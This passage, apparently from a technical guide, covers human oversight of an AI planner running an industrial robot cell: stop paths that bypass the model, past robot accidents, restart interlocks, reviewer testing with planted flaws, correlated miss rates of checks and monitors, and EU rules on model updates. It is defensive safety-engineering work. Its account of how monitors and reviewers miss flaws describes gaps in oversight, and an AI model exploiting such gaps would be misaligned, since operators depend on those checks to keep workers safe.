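A stop request should go straight from the button to the safety controller and the motors, and only afterwards to the planner. The planner may also request a stop, but it must not be able to delay or cancel one. If the cell accepts spoken commands, simple software should intercept the word "stop" before it reaches the model, and trigger a pause. This is only a convenience, since speech recognition can fail in a noisy factory. Edits to the remaining plan can go through the planner, because the arm can wait while the planner processes them.

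A stop signal that bypasses the model can still fail. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AIBased Mobile* (2026), a hazard analysis of mobile robots, includes a scenario in which radio interference blocks a wireless emergency stop. The robot doesn't confirm commands, so the lost command goes undetected at both ends. In a safer design, the remote control sends a signal continuously, and the robot stops when the signal disappears.

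### What past accidents show about review and override

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford factory in Michigan, went to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a problem. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that he climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck him from behind and killed him. No one found his body for half an hour. The manufacturer, Litton, later paid his estate damages in a settlement.

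No AI was involved. Reviewing the vehicle's task would probably have changed nothing, because fetching a part was an ordinary job and the danger came from a person in its path. Someone would have had to see the vehicle coming to use an emergency stop. Shutting the vehicles down and locking out their power before anyone entered the rack would have prevented the death.

In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot that also had no AI. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. According to Posch, Urada accidentally activated the arm, which crushed him, and his colleagues didn't know how to turn it off. An override existed, and it might have shortened the time he was trapped if they had learned to use it.

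In a third case, at a US die-casting plant in 1984, a 34-year-old operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal while the robot was running, and the back of the machine crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. OSHA's manual describes what appears to be the same accident, in which the robot pinned a worker against a post. It lists as possible causes guarding that let the worker in without stopping the robot and a badly placed post that created the crushing point. A better review of the robot's program could have identified the gap between the machine and the post, but the reliable remedy would have been a fence that stopped the robot when someone entered.

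These accidents all happened when people left the normal routine to fetch, repair or clean something. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies that found many robot accidents during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. One Swedish study, which Helander and colleagues summarise, counted 15 accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years, or one per 45 robot-years. Pressing the wrong control was a common cause. The figures are more than 40 years old and predate modern safeguards, but they are still a reason for care with overrides, because stopping an AI-made plan often leads to someone walking into the cell to sort out the result.

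### Taking over and restarting

Before entering the example cell, the operator should switch it to manual mode and take the key. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls for a lockable mode switch whose key can be removed in every position, or an equally safe access code. While the operator controls the arm with the pendant, no other source, including the AI planner and any remote supervisor, may be able to move it. For jobs that don't need power, such as clearing chips from the vise, the operator should lock the power out instead.

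Restarting a robot needs as much care as stopping it. In another of OSHA's accident examples, a service worker cleaned a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could resume, and the robot started moving without anyone having decided to restart it and struck the worker.

A restart interlock prevents this by keeping the robot still until someone resets it from outside the danger area. The reset should only make a start possible, and starting should take a second deliberate action. OSHA's manual allows automatic restarts after a category 2 stop if the system continuously detects people and can confirm that nobody is left in the space. An automatic restart works after a brief interruption by a passer-by, but not when someone has come in to change the job.

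Suppose the operator stops arm A at the door of machine 2, moves it clear with the pendant and puts blank 14 on a bench. If the old plan resumed where it left off, the arm would reach the vise without a blank, and the machine would cut air or drive the tool into the jaws. The arm could also hit the door frame on its first movement, because it would move straight to the plan's next point from its new position instead of from the door.

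For a stop like this, the restart could go as follows:

1. The operator records why the arm stopped and fixes the cause, in this case by refitting the soft jaws or choosing another vise.
2. The operator leaves the cell, checks that nobody is inside, closes the gate and resets the interlock.
3. The software measures the joint positions again and reads the doors, vises, grippers and tray. The operator confirms what no sensor can detect, such as the type of jaws and any damage.
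4. The planner receives this state and writes a new plan, which goes through the usual checks.
5. A person approves the new plan, and the arm makes its first movement at reduced speed.

Step 3 has to replace the planner's memory as well as the cell's records. GPT-4o-mini's refusals after the camera reconnected show how an old state can remain in the conversation. The software should therefore give the planner its full instructions and a fresh description of the cell, so that nothing depends on the conversation from before the stop.

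After a short pause, the arm can continue with the same plan without a full restart if nobody has entered the cell, every measured value is still within tolerance, the approval hasn't expired and the operator knows why the arm paused. Otherwise the stop ends the approval. Under production pressure, people will be tempted to treat every stop as a short pause. OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot hazards because people in a hurry miss startup steps and fail to notice where others are standing. The software should use the gate, the sensors and the clock to determine whether a full restart is needed, and the operator should have no button to skip the checks.

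## Testing the oversight and repeating it after changes

The illustrative cell now has automatic checks, a rule for referring plans, a review screen, approvals that expire and an exit for every step. Flawed plans can still run even if each part passes its own test, because two parts may miss the same flaw. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation. A factory can evaluate its own review the same way before production starts.

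### A test series for the whole cell

| Test | What the engineers do | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Send flawed plans through the normal route, mixed with sound ones | A check or a reviewer stops every flawed plan, and the sound plans run |
| Stop drills | Withdraw approval at random points in a plan | The arm follows the approved exit for that step |
| Lost communication | Cut the link to the planner, the gateway or the review screen | The cell waits or takes its exit, and never reuses an old approval |
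| Changed scene | Move a blank, swap the jaws or put a batch on hold after approval | The gateway refuses to start the plan |
| Two reviewers | Give both people the same plans without letting them confer | They miss different flaws |

The reviewers' test should have about the same share of flawed plans as the plans they review in production. If half the test plans were flawed, reviewers would search harder than they normally do. In the earlier example, 4 of the 40 plans referred each shift were flawed, so a test with 60 flaws needs about 600 plans. Reading them takes 15 hours, which the factory can spread over 15 shifts. The factory can also use the 540 sound plans to measure the false-alarm rate.

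Engineers tend to plant flaws that are easy to invent, such as a wrong number. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The other seven were all cases where Litvak had deleted information. A factory's test set therefore needs plans with a missing step and orders with a missing detail, such as the bracket's ground faces.

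The test flaws must also differ from those used to tune the plan checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on software security, cites a model whose score on a benchmark for finding vulnerable code fell from 68% to about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. If engineers test the plan checks on the same flaws they used to tune them, the result will be similarly inflated.

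Even a good test set measures detection of only the kinds of flaw it contains. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, according to Ghanem. They also found 18 previously unknown real vulnerabilities, but no one knew the total, so a hit rate for these can't be calculated.

Engineers should cut the link both while the cell is idle and just after the arm has received a movement command, when repeating the command could do the most harm. After restoring the link, they should check that the planner starts from a fresh description of the cell. They should also check that the cell waits when a reviewer doesn't answer.

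In the changed-scene test, the robot should run the plan when the blank is untouched but not when it has slid 3 mm along the gripper's fingers. Swapping the jaws also tests whether people update the record.

Engineers can run most of these tests in the digital twin first, then in the real cell with cheap blanks and everyone outside the fence. They have to test some stops with the heaviest blank at full speed.

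### How much a result proves

A reviewer who catches 54 of 60 planted flaws has a measured hit rate of 90%, but another 60 flaws would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, puts the true rate between about 80% and 95%, at 95% confidence. Testing with four times as many flaws would roughly halve that range, to between 86% and 93% if the reviewer caught 216 of 240.

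Comparing two tests takes even more data. If the same reviewer catches 48 of 60 flaws after a change of screen, the measured rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, but this difference could easily be chance. The factory would need about 200 flaws in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. With 60 in each, it would have that chance only if the rate fell to about 70%. The factory can run its machine checks on thousands of planted flaws overnight, so it can measure their catch rate far more precisely than its reviewers'.

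After 300 stop drills without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If stops failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successful drills in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If people stop the arm twice a shift, a failure rate near 1% could still mean about one failed stop every 50 shifts.

If engineers choose the random points for Gill-Lakhowal's stop drills uniformly in time, most will fall within the long steps. Suppose the vise takes 2 seconds to close in a plan that lasts 60. About 10 of the 300 drills would interrupt that step, and even if all 10 succeeded, the stop could still fail up to 26% of the time there. If engineers instead choose one of the seven steps at random and then a moment within it, each step gets about 43 drills, and 43 successes lower that limit to about 7%.

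These figures are far from the failure rates that standards require of safety functions. If one flawed plan in 100 could injure someone, as in the earlier comparison, a reviewer would have to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the dangerous plans to match performance level d. A 10% miss rate is 1,000 times that limit.

Testing could not prove that a better reviewer met the required rate either. The reviewer would have to catch about 30,000 planted dangerous plans without a single miss, which would take 60 years at two per shift. The result would also be valid only if the reviewer's miss rate stayed constant throughout, but in Anthropic's experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Engineers can't specify conditions that keep a person's miss rate constant, as they can for the failure rate of a relay or a brake.

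### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose engineers plant one flaw in each of 100 plans. The machine checks miss 20 flaws, and reviewers who see all 100 plans miss 25. If the misses are independent, five flaws (20% × 25% = 5%) get past both layers.

Now suppose the flaws are of two kinds. Eighty are visible in the cell's records and on the screen. The other 20 depend on facts that are hard to find in either place, such as the type of jaws. Within each kind, the misses are independent:

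| Kind of flaw | Planted | Missed by checks | Missed by reviewers | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 80 | 4 (5%) | 8 (10%) | 0.4 |
| Hard to find | 20 | 16 (80%) | 17 (85%) | 13.6 |
| All | 100 | 20 (20%) | 25 (25%) | 14 |

Each layer has the same overall miss rate as before, but 14 flaws get through instead of five. Reviewers catch 75% of all the flaws but only 6 of the 20 (30%) that pass the machine checks. A factory that wants to know what reviewers add should therefore test them on flaws that its machine checks miss.

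Ghanem gives the general formula for an AI model that makes errors and a checker that looks for them. The same algebra applies to two layers of checking, with m₁ and m₂ as the chances that each layer misses a particular flaw:

P(both miss) = average m₁ × average m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive when the flaws that are hard for one layer to catch are also hard for the other. Here it is 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09, so it contributes more to the combined miss rate of 0.14 than the product, 0.05, does. The idea comes from earlier work on software reliability. In one experiment that Ghanem describes, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

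Based on the table's figures, if reviewers caught every visible flaw, the total getting through would fall only from 14 to 13.6. If engineers added jaw types and similar facts to the records, and the checks then missed 30% of the hard flaws instead of 80%, the total would fall to about 5.5.

The rule that selects plans for human review is also a layer of oversight. If the cell refers only half of the 20 flawed plans that pass the checks, reviewers catch about 3 of those 10, and about 17 flawed plans run. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, including flaws the reviewers are never shown. Engineers can measure the same thing in a robot cell by inserting flaws before the first check and counting how many of the flawed plans would have reached the arm.

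Two reviewers can also miss the same flaws. If each misses 15 of 60 flaws and their misses are independent, both should miss about 4 of the same ones. If both miss the same 11, the second reviewer has caught only 4 of the first one's 15 misses, and the factory is paying a second reviewer for little extra protection. More training may not help if the screen leaves out a fact that both reviewers need.

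When the checker is a second language model, Ghanem suggests comparing its miss rate on the planner's own errors with its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. Suppose the checker misses 12 of 60 flaws planted by engineers (20%) but 15 of 30 made by the planner (50%). The ratio is 2.5, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean the checker is independent of the planner. A test with only the engineers' flaws would have hidden the higher miss rate, so the factory should save the planner's real mistakes for later tests. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each class of flaw, because a checker can be independent on one class and not on another. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

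### Changes that should trigger a retest

| Change | What it can affect | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Kinds of flaw, confidence scores, number of referrals | All planted flaws through the checks; new calibration; a reviewer test |
| New prompt or skill names | Choice and order of steps | Past jobs again, with a comparison of old and new plans |
| New or changed skill | Preconditions, limits and exits | The skill itself, and stop drills during it |
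| New tool | Grip, reach, load and tolerances | Changed-scene tests and stops under full load |
| New product | Facts that the records don't contain | New planted flaws for that product |
| New layout | Paths, camera views and distances to safeguards | Simulation, stop drills and the safety distances |
| New screen, staffing or targets | Reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates | A reviewer test |

A new model version can change the reviewers' workload even if its accuracy is about the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At those rates, the illustrative cell's 400 plans would lead to 118 or 157 referrals a shift, a difference of almost an hour of reading.

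Small changes in wording are worth testing as well. In a study that Ghanem cites, trivial renaming in code reversed GPT-4's judgement of whether the code was vulnerable in about one case in six. Newer models may be steadier, but an engineer who renames "vise 1" in the prompt shouldn't assume the plans will stay the same.

A supplier can change the planner by updating its model in the cloud, without anyone at the factory doing anything. The factory should therefore fix the model version in its contract and settings. It can then run a new version alongside the old one for several shifts, sending only the old version's plans to the robot, and have someone read the plans that differ. Ghanem advises keeping the test flaws confidential and replacing them regularly so nobody can tune a system to pass.

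### Whether a model update is a substantial modification

The EU's Machinery Regulation has its own test for changes. Under Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use is a substantial modification only if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
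2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery, including a new conformity assessment. This applies to a factory that modifies its own robot cell, because only non-professional users are exempt.

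An ordinary model update in the illustrative cell would probably not qualify. The new model may write different plans, but the fence, the gate switch and the speed limits still protect people, so nobody needs to add a guard. However, the factory might also take down part of the fence when it installs the new model, so that people can work at the tray. If the manufacturer didn't foresee this, and the opening needs a light curtain that engineers have to connect to a modified safety controller, the change meets all three conditions.

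The legal test is therefore a poor guide to when to retest the oversight. A new model that made the robot load the wrong alloy ten times as often could ruin a production run without requiring new guards.

It is unsettled how specifically a manufacturer must foresee software updates. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) calls for the risk assessment to address updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market or into use. A manufacturer could name the permitted models and the tests each must pass, or could write only that "the AI model may change". The second version would cover almost any update, and it is doubtful that a court would accept it.

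It is also unclear which protective measures count. The preamble refers to "new significant protective measures", which could include a new software limit on where the arm may go. The definition is narrower, because it mentions guards, protective devices, stability and strength.

The duties fall on whoever carries out the modification. When an AI supplier updates a cloud model, that could be the supplier, the integrator who connected the model or the factory that left automatic updates on.

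An official guide to the Regulation may answer some of this, but it was still in preparation in April 2026 and would not be binding, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions reports that one drafting group is covering substantial modification and another is covering AI-powered safety functions. In a discussion of seat belts at the April meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text rather than the guide's interpretation.

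The AI Act has separate provisions on substantial modification, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes guidelines on them as still in development. EUROGIP points out that, for machinery, much will depend on the delegated acts due by August 2028.

Until these questions have answers, a factory can ask the manufacturer to list in writing which model updates the risk assessment covers. It should also keep its own record of planner versions, because the Regulation's logging duty may not cover a planner that stays outside the safety functions. The duty concerns the software a machine needs to run safely, according to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade article.

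### Signs that oversight is getting worse

Tests before production can't cover every action sequence, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, so the factory also needs measures that it can follow from shift to shift. Each has an obvious reading that may be wrong:

| Measure | Obvious reading | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time falls | Reviewers have become careless | The screen may be better or the plans more familiar |
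| Rejection rate falls | The planner has improved | Reviewers may be missing more flaws |
| Correction rate rises | Reviewers are paying attention | They may be changing sound plans |
| Overrides fall | The robot is behaving well | People may have stopped watching, or fear a penalty for stopping the line |
| Reports of near misses rise | The cell has become more dangerous | People may have started to report events they used to ignore |

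Approval time is especially hard to interpret. With the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people became faster but not meaningfully more accurate. A factory would have overrated the display if it looked only at speed, or rejected it if it treated every fall in reading time as carelessness.

The rejection rate can be just as ambiguous. In the illustrative cell, reviewers with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5% reject about 4.8 of the 40 referred plans each shift. That number falls to about 3.4 if the planner improves and only 2 of the 40 are flawed, but it falls by the same amount if the planner stays the same and overload cuts the hit rate to 40%. Testing reviewers with planted flaws can show whether the planner got better or the reviewers got worse. A rejection rate of zero is easier to interpret. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system with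 a known error rate isn't really reviewing it.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for rejections and reading individual cases alongside the rates, since a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. In a robot cell, an engineer could read ten corrected plans a month and judge whether each change was an improvement.

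When people catch a flaw only after the robot has started, the total response time doesn't show where the delay occurred. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the response time into the time from the action to the monitor's alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the remedy. If an alert appears within a second but nobody looks at it for five minutes, a faster monitor would save at most a second.

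The factory should decide in advance what result will make it act, because a manager under production pressure can easily explain away a bad one. With two planted flaws a shift, a reviewer sees 40 in 20 shifts. A reviewer who still catches 90% of flaws on average would miss eight or more of those 40 only about 4% of the time. Eight misses would therefore be a reasonable trigger for checking the screen and the workload, and for sending more plans to a second reviewer until the cause is clear.
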